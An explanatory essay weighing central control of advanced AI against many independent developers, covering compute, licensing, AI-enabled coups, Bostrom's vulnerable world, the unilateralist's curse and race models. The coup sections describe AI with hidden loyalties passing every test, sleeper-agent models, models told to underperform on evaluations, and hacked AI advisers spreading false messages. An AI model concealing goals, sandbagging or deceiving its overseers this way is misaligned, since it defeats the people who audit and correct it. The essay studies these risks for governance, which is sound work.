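# Central control of advanced AI compared with independent sources and unrestricted acceleration

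## What central control, independent sources and unrestricted acceleration mean

Central control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means that one body, public or private, decides who may build, run or use the most capable AI, and no equal body can overrule or replace it. Supporters mostly fear what many separate developers might do. Opponents fear the controlling body more, but they disagree about the alternative. Some want many independent suppliers of AI under binding rules, and others want development to go as fast as possible with no rules aimed at AI. Much of the dispute's vocabulary dates from 2023, and by December 2026 it had appeared in bills in the US Congress.

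### Models, weights and compute

A model is the program at the core of an AI system. It learns from examples how to turn text, images or other data into an output. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned and determine how much each part of an input counts. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on when developers should release such models, treats weights as central to the debate about openness because anyone who has them can reuse and adapt the model. A developer cannot recall copies others have already made. "Open source" is a narrower term. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, reserves it for models whose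 code, training data and documentation are also public. With a closed model, users send requests to the company's servers, and the company can refuse those requests.

Compute is the hardware and processing time needed to train and run AI, which in practice means specialised chips in large data centres. It matters to the dispute because few can afford enough of it and, since it is physical, a government can restrict its sale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Bengio and colleagues still classed it as hypothetical in February 2026. Plans for a single AI project are usually about AGI rather than the products now on sale.

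Those products are already very capable. Within months, models now approach the maximum scores on mathematics, scientific reasoning and coding tests designed to last for years, according to the investor Benaich (2026) in *The State of AI Report 2026*. Models now contribute to mathematical proofs and outpace human experts at finding software flaws, and AI has hundreds of millions of daily users, Parekh (2026) wrote in November in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two leading companies. AI also does part of the work of building AI. Benaich cites an internal Anthropic index on which the company's model Claude led 26% of the measured research and development work on models in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with human researchers setting the tasks and supervising. Benaich describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Parekh includes only Anthropic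 and OpenAI. Open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

An independent source is a developer or provider of AI that can keep operating and behave differently without another provider's permission. The number of independent sources can therefore differ from the number of companies that build frontier models. Ten firms that resell one company's model amount to one source, because that company can cut all ten off. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines counts as a source, at least until it needs a newer version.

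Plurality means that users can turn to several independent sources and that those sources can check one another. Either condition can fail even when there are many sources. Users may find it impractical to move their data and tools, which is why interoperability (the ability of products from different makers to work together) comes up so often in this debate. Several models may also make the same mistakes on the same questions, which researchers call correlated errors. Where these are common, asking a second model adds little.

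### Four things that can be centralised

Power becomes concentrated when the ability to make and enforce decisions shifts to fewer people or organisations. People who argue about "centralising AI" may be talking about who builds models, who owns chips and data centres, who grants permission, or who writes the rules. These often go together, but one can be centralised without the others.

Central control is most literal when it applies to building AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government brings all AGI development into a single project under its direct control, and places this at the extreme end of a range of possible government controls. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, compares one such project with several. Forethought also describes a mixed arrangement in which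 one project trains the models and many companies adapt them and compete to sell access. Customers could then choose among many sellers, but by the definition above there would still be one source, since every seller would depend on the project.

Whoever owns the compute can prevent others from building advanced AI without a legal ban. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four institutions, modelled partly on nuclear inspection and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One possible step is to sell the most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to a joint project of the United States and its allies. Other developers could keep their legal right to train a large model but lack the chips to do it. The proposal acknowledges that this would concentrate power, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Ownership of compute can also become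 concentrated without anyone planning it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes a cloud computing market that has consolidated around a few providers. A developer that rents all its machines from a rival depends on that rival, even if the two are separate companies.

Licensing forbids an activity unless an authority permits it beforehand, and the authority decides case by case which developers or models may go ahead. The power to write rules is more general. For example, a legislature can require every developer to pass a safety test and leave courts to punish those who do not, without any official approving anything in advance. Both powers are open to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, often by keeping out their rivals.

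Bills now before Congress show that permission to release AI models can be centralised without centralising who builds them or who writes the rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, is a full licensing scheme under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. It would leave developers as separate companies and would not override stronger state laws, and independent organisations would do the testing. A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would include the power to block a model but no binding federal safety standards, so the government could stop a release without having written general rules for what counts as safe.

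The United States already has something like central permission for AI models, and it developed with hardly any published rules. An executive order of June 2, 2026 expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models, according to a client summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. Six weeks later, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still unpublished by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) called the arrangement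 a licensing system in all but name. Several rival companies kept building models throughout this period.

The reverse case, with one dominant developer and no regulator, is for now hypothetical at the frontier. It could arise if one leading company pulled so far ahead that the others gave up, in a country with no law on whom it must serve or what it must test. Development would then be as centralized as in a government project, but no public authority would give permission or write rules. The company would still decide who could use its own servers.

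### A grid with two axes

Most of the dispute is about how many independent sources of AI there are and how strong the binding rules on them are. These two questions give four combinations.

| | Few independent sources | Many independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong binding rules** | Central control | Protected plurality |
| **Weak binding rules** | Unregulated monopoly | Unrestricted acceleration |

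Protected plurality means several independent sources under rules that all must obey, including rules that keep any one of them from absorbing or shutting out the rest. Unrestricted acceleration means developing AI as fast as possible with no rules aimed at AI. It is a policy, while the other three entries are states of affairs. It goes in the lower right cell because its supporters expect open competition to produce many sources, but whether it would is one of the main disputes.

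The grid is crude in at least two other ways. It measures how strong the rules are but not their purpose, so a law that reserves AI for one project and a law that requires large providers to let customers leave both count as "strong". The left-hand cells also overlap. A monopolist that decides who may use the most capable AI, and that nobody can overrule, fits the definition of a central control authority even if nobody planned for one. In the grid, "central control" means the deliberate version, in which binding rules exclude other developers or make them follow orders.

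Licensing is the hardest policy to place. A developer that needs a regulator's approval is still an independent source, since the regulator is not a rival provider. A licensing scheme belongs in the upper right if the regulator licenses many developers and answers to courts, but it moves to the upper left if the regulator refuses nearly everyone or if no court or legislature can correct it. The wording of a licensing law does not determine which will happen. The United States in late 2026 fits none of the four cells well. It has a few strong companies, open-weight models close behind them, and a gatekeeper whose rules are largely unpublished.

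Each position except one has declared supporters.

- Central control: the journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take the companies over, and the four-institution proposal would, in its last phase, fold private and national developers into the allied project.
- Protected plurality: Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, comes closest with defensive acceleration (d/acc), the proposal in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, rather than all technologies alike; *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) combines competing open-source, public and private models with independent oversight bodies that have subpoena power.
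- Unrestricted acceleration: its best-known movement is effective acceleration (e/acc), whose founder Guillaume Verdon debated Buterin in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), and its best-known text is the manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to which, as Fortune (2023) reported, Buterin's essay was a reply.
- Unregulated monopoly: none of these writers wants it, and it figures in the dispute as an outcome that others might bring about by mistake.

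Forethought's researchers are harder to assign to one of these positions. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that anyone who takes seriously the possibility of AGI leading to a world government has more reason to want the first AGI project to be multilateral and led by governments.

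People often argue as if the grid had only one axis. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive offers two futures, one in which a handful of companies holds power through superintelligence and one in which people hold it in a decentralised way (Altman, 2026). This choice concerns who holds power and leaves open how strong the rules should be, although the statement also asks for democratic decisions about AI. Another OpenAI statement adds governments and individuals to the list of those who should not concentrate power, but that still addresses only who holds it. The debate between open and closed models is also framed along a single axis, and *Beyond the Binary* proposes that how openly a developer may release each model should depend on demonstrated safety.

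A single scale from control to freedom has no place for someone who wants ten competing developers under strict law. Opponents of regulation will group that person with advocates of a government monopoly, while advocates of a single project may object that ten developers amount to no control. The scale also hides what its two ends may have in common. Unchained reported Buterin's complaint that both the accelerationists and their critics had too many plans that would give a small group extreme and opaque power. Forethought treats the strength of rules and the number of sources as separate axes when it asks how much government regulation could slow a race between several Western projects without merging them.

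## Arguments that one controller of advanced AI is dangerous

People who fear a single controller of advanced AI worry that the controller could use it to seize power, that outsiders could lose the means to check the controller, that the controller's mistakes could go uncorrected, and that a bad outcome could last indefinitely. These worries are distinct, because a well-meaning controller may still make mistakes that nobody corrects, and a controller who seizes power may lose it within a year.

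### Seizure of power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of the worry that someone could use advanced AI to seize power. Its definition of a coup includes military takeovers and "executive coups", in which a head of state strips the courts and legislature of their powers until no effective check remains.

1. Every ruler so far, dictators included, has needed many people to cooperate: soldiers, officials and workers.
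2. Some of those people refuse orders they think illegal or wrong, which limits what a ruler can do.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work.
4. A leader could arrange for that AI to obey where people would have refused.
5. Therefore one person or a small group could seize a state, even an established democracy.

The claim that rulers need cooperation has the most historical support. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that other soldiers will go along with it. Nobody wants to end up on the losing side, so plotters capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. Even after a coup succeeds, the rest of society can make the country hard to run. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders handed power back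 because of widespread dissatisfaction. He suggests that with capable enough AI, such rulers might replace the people who will not cooperate.

Singh's account also implies that plotters need only a fraction of the armed forces, and the same would hold for military AI systems. Davidson thinks 10% of these systems might be enough if they secretly obeyed the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

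The claim that AI could do the work of soldiers and officials is a forecast. Forethought's report assumes systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025, Forethought described such capabilities as much more advanced than anything then available. AI has since made some progress toward them and now does some of the work of building new models, but that work is different from running a ministry or an army.

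The claim that AI would obey where people refuse needs the most support, because developers will be under pressure to make AI follow the law. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three "risk factors" that could overcome that pressure: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI. An AI's "loyalty" here means only whose orders or interests its training leads it to serve.

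Military robots could become openly loyal to one leader through seemingly legitimate steps. A president who is commander-in-chief has a plausible reason to ask that they follow presidential orders. In a war scare, the armed forces may deploy the robots before anyone has decided what they should do when an order conflicts with the law. Current military AI offers little guidance because it follows instructions and leaves legal judgement to human operators.

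A second developer helps least with this danger because the government owns the robots and decides which software runs on them. The developer could refuse to supply such a system, or supply one that rejects unlawful orders, but Davidson accepts in the AXRP interview that only the government could install a rival model. He also thinks a handful of companies might be in a weak position to bargain with a determined executive. Rules about who commands military AI address the problem more directly. Forethought proposes, for instance, that no single person should be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup.

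Hidden loyalty is more likely to begin inside a company. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the researchers with obedient AI. The executive tells these systems to build the next model so that it passes every test and appears to serve everyone, but secretly advances the executive's interests. That model helps to build its successor with the same hidden aim, and so on until the armed forces buy a later model. All of this could happen without any other human knowing. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", demonstration models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, although the 2025 report described such deception as still basic and easy to discover.

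A second developer greatly reduces the danger of hidden loyalties in AI. An auditor whose own AI is much weaker than the developer's may miss a hidden loyalty, and if the leading project audits itself, the AI doing the audit may have the same loyalty it is supposed to find. Two developers of similar ability can audit each other's models. They can also divide control. Davidson imagines a robot that one company's model steers and another company's model can shut down, so that a plotter would have to corrupt both. The models must come from separate projects. If several arms manufacturers all design their weapons with one project's AI, that project could still subvert all of them.

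Exclusive access means that a few people can use capabilities nobody else has, for example to break into military software or plan a political campaign. It can arise because one project pulls ahead, or because executives or officials within a project keep the strongest models to themselves. They may also hide a model's abilities by instructing it to do badly in tests. A second developer at the same level ends the first one's monopoly but doesn't prevent secrecy inside either company, so Forethought also wants employees, auditors and legislators to have access. For dangerous abilities such as weapons design, however, it recommends oversight by several government bodies and no public release.

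The risk factors also reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI researchers can give a model loyalties that others cannot detect, and that model can then help its owner fully while giving everyone else poor advice.

A second developer protects people only if its AI is nearly as good as the first developer's and people use it. In one of the report's hypothetical scenarios, military personnel can choose among several AI advisers, but most consult the best one. A few officers hack it and make it tell everyone that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. According to Singh's theory, that message might be enough for the coup to succeed, and the other advisers don't help because so few personnel consult them.

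Nobody knows how likely any of this is. In the AXRP interview, Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and calls the number "very made up". His rough calculation multiplies two uncertain steps, at 40% each, to get 16%. He then wonders whether he should go higher because a coup could come through either a company or the government. He also describes obstacles to a company coup. Someone might test a stored copy of the model years later with better methods and expose the plot. A real military would run hundreds of different systems, and a plotter would need hidden control over enough of them.

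The best historical evidence on whether a company could stage a coup comes from arms manufacturers. Davidson knows of none that has used its own weapons to take over the state it supplies. He suggests this is because manufacturers have no soldiers and several of them would have to collude. An AI company that supplied autonomous weapons and had no comparable competitor would face neither obstacle. That is a good reason to want more than one supplier, but it does not show that several would be safe. According to the report, a single project makes the risk significantly higher, and a serious risk remains even with several.

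### Loss of checks

Davidson and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* that a single controller could escape scrutiny without breaking any law. Their main premise is that competing projects restrain one another, and keep some distance from the government, without anyone having to design that restraint. Merging the projects would remove it, so the merged project would have more power than any of its predecessors and fewer people able to limit it.

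Rival developers have the expertise to recognise wrongdoing and a motive to expose it. They also have a reason to prove to customers that their models serve society and not just the developer. A merger removes both pressures and pools the projects' resources. It also reduces everyone else's access, because competitors have to sell better products sooner and at lower prices, whereas a monopolist can keep its best system to itself. Davidson and Hadshar consider this a serious loss because they have in mind AI that would greatly extend what people can do, not slightly better chatbots. Other countries would lose too, because, as Davidson points out in the AXRP interview, rivalry between American companies lowers the price they pay.

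Davidson and Hadshar also expect a single project to become more entangled with the government than any one of several would, because officials have limited attention and there is only one president. The project would gain the government's resources, and the two centres of power would become less independent of each other. However, competition between developers is weak protection against this if the White House can dictate who gets their new models, as Constantin reported.

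Forethought's researchers conclude, in what they call a rough research note, that "it's very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad." Their very uncertain best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", because of the risks from power concentration. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several.

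Their guess depends on how they rate other dangers. They would change their minds if, for example, only a central project could keep thieves from copying its models. They also put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. A reader who thinks that chance is much higher could fully agree with them about lost checks and still prefer one project.

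One objection is that power will concentrate anyway, so opposing a merger achieves little. Training costs are rising, a company whose AI improves itself might leave the others behind, and governments may take over for reasons of national security. Forethought's coup report also predicts fewer frontier projects in future. Davidson and Hadshar reply that there could be fewer projects and still be more than one. If it costs C to develop AGI and the whole market brings in R, two projects that split the revenue equally can both cover their costs as long as R is greater than 2C. This calculation is too optimistic because it holds R fixed, when competition would probably push prices down, but it does show that high costs alone do not imply a monopoly.

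Forethought suggests rules to stop one developer from pulling too far ahead. The leader would have to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. Its researchers also observe that governments can address national security through contracts and partnerships without merging AI projects. The frontier in late 2026, with two or three leading companies, fits their expectation so far. Davidson thinks that having just two separate labs would already bring much of the reduction in coup risk.

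The other main objection is that a central project could have checks built in. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them. Courts and legislative committees could oversee it, and the law could bar it from lobbying or buying media companies. Davidson and Hadshar accept that such a design would help, but they reply that these checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. A company with rivals loses customers if it stops offering good products, whereas a monopoly could stop sharing its models without losing customers to a rival. They have seen no plan that comes close to explaining what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

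The reply is sound about incentives, but it understates how much competition also depends on policy. Antitrust law discourages monopoly, governments can order companies to merge, and a runaway leader might be powerful enough to defy the compulsory sales that Davidson and Hadshar would impose on it. Still, a rival is harder to remove than an internal check. The people who run a central project may only have to stop observing an internal check, whereas they would have to defeat a rival that has its own staff, chips and customers, and every reason to resist.

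Davidson later told AXRP that a very carefully designed central project could probably lower the risk of a coup below its present level, because so little now constrains the companies. He thought several well-regulated projects would lower it further. His argument against a single controller therefore favors several regulated projects, and does not show that leaving companies alone is safe.

### Errors with no correction

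Even a controller that keeps every promise will make mistakes. People with several independent sources of AI can compare them, switch between them, and keep working when one fails. A single source's failures will tend to spread further and last longer because its users lack these options.

In engineering, a single point of failure is a component whose failure brings down the whole system. Forethought's coup report applies the term to a central AI project. The government and the armed forces would depend on the project for all their AI, and any flaw an attacker could exploit would be present everywhere. The argument is weaker if separate projects have the same flaws.

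The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a political version of the argument in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could be good, bad or neutral. Its great advantage would be that it could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, but the great risk is that "All the eggs are in one basket."

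When one state adopts a ruinous policy today, Bostrom notes, competitors overtake or invade it, some of its people leave, technology arrives from elsewhere, and better-run countries inspire reform. None of these corrections would work against a bad singleton. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* emphasizes that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Similarly, a customer cut off by the only AI provider would have no other provider to turn to. But a national AI authority is far from a singleton. As long as other countries have capable AI of their own, most of the corrections Bostrom lists still operate, though citizens of the authority's own country may find them slow and distant.

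A single controller may also be slow to notice its mistakes. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan describes how totalitarian governments missed disasters that their own leaders wanted to avoid. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such failures happened partly because one man's quirks could decide everything, and partly because subordinates feared that warning of a disaster would sound disloyal. Caplan adds that these regimes did well at goals they could reach by brute mobilisation, and that Stalin obtained nuclear weapons remarkably quickly. A central AI project might likewise be good at building what its leaders had asked for but bad at learning that they had asked for the wrong thing. The effect should be much weaker in a democracy, where an official who reports a problem risks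 at most their career.

Even a controller that welcomes bad news may lack the knowledge it needs. Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the facts on which an economy depends are always scattered among people who know their own circumstances. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are sailing half-empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone next week. A central board can collect statistics, but these combine things whose differences may be decisive. Prices make better use of scattered knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without knowing why it is scarce. Hayek was responding to the economist Oskar Lange, who defended a form of market socialism, but the essay also criticises private monopoly, which it calls a "halfway house" between central planning and competition.

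Hayek concedes that a group of well-chosen experts may well be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose the experts. Training a frontier model depends heavily on scientific knowledge, but deciding what people should be able to do with it depends much more on local knowledge, such as which refusals get in a nurse's way or which errors matter on a particular farm. Hayek's argument is therefore stronger against an authority that decides how everyone may use AI than against one that only trains it. If one project trained the models and many companies adapted them, much of his objection would not apply, but the project would still be a single point of failure.

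A defender of central control could answer that AI will gather local knowledge on a scale no planning board could manage in 1945. That would weaken the argument but not clearly defeat it. The problem Hayek described was partly the volume of information, but also that much of it changes daily and exists only in someone's familiarity with a job. An AI assistant beside every worker might pick up a good deal of this knowledge, but how much is an empirical question.

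Inefficiency does not necessarily bring a controller down either. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that a dictator could leave ordinary economic decisions to markets and reserve the important ones for AI that obeys the dictator. The country would then keep much of the efficiency Hayek valued without any of the political freedom. He says he has not worked out whether this would succeed.

### Permanence

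Most bad governments end eventually. The last argument is that one equipped with advanced AI might not. Bostrom writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. Caplan's chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat", supplies the historical reasoning:

1. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended through foreign conquest or because new leaders gave up totalitarian rule.
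2. Both depended on the existence of freer countries, which could win wars and whose prosperity made party elites lose faith.
3. A regime with no free countries outside it, and with a solution to the problem of succession, would face neither threat.
4. Such a regime could therefore last indefinitely.

The history fits the first two premises fairly well. Nazi Germany had no serious internal opposition and fell only to military defeat. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and change came from their successors. Communist rule was very secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and conditions were comparatively good when reform began, so Caplan rejects the common view that these systems collapsed because they did not work. Caplan argues in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume that such regimes were undone by a dilemma, since contact with the outside world exposed their future leaders to evidence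 that other people lived better, while isolation made them fall behind their rivals. A world state would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals to overtake it if it stagnated. Caplan admits that the sample is tiny, because the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that they amount to one observation.

Caplan's chapter discusses AI less than its use in this debate might suggest. The technologies he expects to solve the problem of succession are brain scans and genetic screening to weed out secret sceptics, drugs that make people docile, and life extension for the leader. He expects better surveillance to make little difference, since fear already kept populations in line and the real threat came from doubters within the party. His reasoning still applies to AI. If AI held the senior posts, fewer human doubters could rise to the top, and Forethought's report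 suggests that coup leaders could use AI to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future.

Caplan is sceptical that AI could create a world regime. Bostrom had suggested that the first country to achieve a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the rest. Caplan replies in a footnote that modern communications make it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a monopoly for long enough. Forethought disagrees, arguing that self-improving AI could turn a short lead into an enormous one. The argument that a worldwide regime would be permanent depends heavily on who is right, because if rivals catch up within months, there will still be an outside world to compare the regime with.

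Caplan also estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. The estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. These are one economist's judgements, offered to make disagreement precise, but they show that Caplan sees political unification as the source of almost all the danger. This argument is about governments and does not carry over directly to AI suppliers. Caplan's main safeguard is the existence of many independent countries, which a single national AI project could leave in place and which ten AI companies under one world government would not replace.

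80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes how much a regime would have to do to become permanent. It would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by capturing a great power or a world government. Then it would have to eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. Each step could fail, which is a good reason to think the outcome is unlikely. People who worry about it anyway do so mostly because it would last so long.

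Caplan also argues that movements which see a grave danger and demand great sacrifices to meet it have often led to totalitarian rule, so fear of some other catastrophe could become the reason for creating a world government. He repeats the warning in his Econlib (2008) summary of the chapter. The warning is no answer to someone who thinks the other catastrophe is likely, and Caplan grants that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil.

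A political order milder than tyranny could also become permanent. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, objected that AI trained to uphold the law might make countries too stable, since the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that this was a difficulty. He said that once a government has automated its offices and army, those systems will already contain some answer to whom they should support in a constitutional crisis, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. He suggested that AI might weigh the broad interests at stake instead of always following the letter of the law, which would mean trusting it with a judgement that people now make.

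## Arguments that many independent developers are more dangerous

The case for central control of AI starts from Caplan's concession that a small risk of totalitarianism can be the lesser evil. If a capability is dangerous enough, the behavior of the least careful developer matters most, and the more developers there are, the more reckless that one is likely to be.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

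Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than good policy.

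In his main illustration, anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Governments might have banned nuclear physics, but students would eventually have rediscovered the easy method. A tiny fraction of them would have used it, out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen.

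The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

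- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

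A world can be vulnerable in Nick Bostrom's sense even if nobody wants to destroy it. In his "safe first strike" scenario, whichever nuclear power attacks first survives almost unharmed, so mutual fear pushes both sides towards attacking. He lists AI among the technologies that might create such incentives. In "worse global warming", a great many people each do slight harm for ordinary reasons, and the combined harm is ruinous. An honest mistake could also cause disaster. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

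How much central control of AI would help depends on the danger. It could greatly reduce the risk of a race or a first strike if the controller covered all the rivals, which a national authority would not. It would reduce honest mistakes only if the controller were more careful than the developers it replaced, and a single government can make such mistakes too, as the United States did with the Castle Bravo nuclear test. Where AI makes destruction easy, the number of people with unrestricted access probably matters more than the number of developers. Bostrom imagines a biological weapon that could kill billions and that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. Twenty developers whose models all refuse to help such a group are safer than one developer that publishes its model's weights, but only if all twenty sets of safeguards hold.

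Bostrom's general remedy is policing good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, together with global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. He illustrates this policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world GDP. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that critics often misread Bostrom. He claims only that mass surveillance would be necessary if, for example, a single misuse of biotechnology could cause a pandemic that kills billions.

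He does not say whether the world should build any of this. He repeats his 2005 warning about world government and adds that even an unused surveillance system would carry a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". But he also gives a reason not to wait until the danger is obvious. Surveillance systems and treaties take years to set up, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. The superpowers feared nuclear war for decades and still achieved only limited disarmament.

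Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. The equivalent for AI would be to keep the most dangerous models on a few companies' servers, which requires strict rules but not a single developer. The hypothesis supports a power to stop dangerous projects, but whoever holds that power doesn't have to build any AI.

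### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions are not enough to make a large group of developers safe, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show with a simple model. Suppose that N developers each consider an irreversible step, such as publishing a powerful model's weights, and that the step would in fact do more harm than good. Each wants only the common good, estimates the value of the step with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If each has an independent probability p of getting this wrong, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

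1 − (1 − p)^N.

The most optimistic developer therefore decides for everyone. In one example, the true value of the step is −1, and the errors in the agents' estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then wrongly takes the step about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

The introduction of wild rabbits to Australia is one historical case used in this argument. Many people in the nineteenth century could have introduced them, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

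A single authority would bring the probability back down to p. Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar rule, under which only the tallest person able to act may decide. This removes the curse, but the decision then depends on one person's biases. A majority vote does better because it follows the median estimate and ignores outliers. Agents who cannot communicate could each demand stronger evidence before acting, especially in larger groups. Scientists have also agreed to hold back without a central authority. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the suspension held until they met at Asilomar in February 1975. The argument therefore supports making irreversible decisions jointly more strongly than it supports merging the developers.

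The curse also has a reverse form, in which any one member can block something good. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each veto a resolution, so the most pessimistic of them decides. An AI authority that needed many separate approvals would have the same problem.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* discusses the original paper's concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg probably would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American documents on the Vietnam War, if he had first imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that the curse usefully corrected them. Neither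 answer establishes which effect is larger in AI. The case for conformity is strongest where a single mistake is irreversible, and few of the dissidents' mistakes were irreversible.

### Races between developers

So far each developer's carefulness has been fixed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how competition changes it. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and five quantities matter:

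- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is low, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

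The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, from cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but the risk for five is still 60%.

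If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. More teams mean a smaller average lead, so the danger again rises with the number of teams. The result can reverse when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At e = 0.5, the formulas give a risk that rises from 56% with two teams to 72% with five when µ = 1, but falls from 3.0% to 1.3% when µ = 5.

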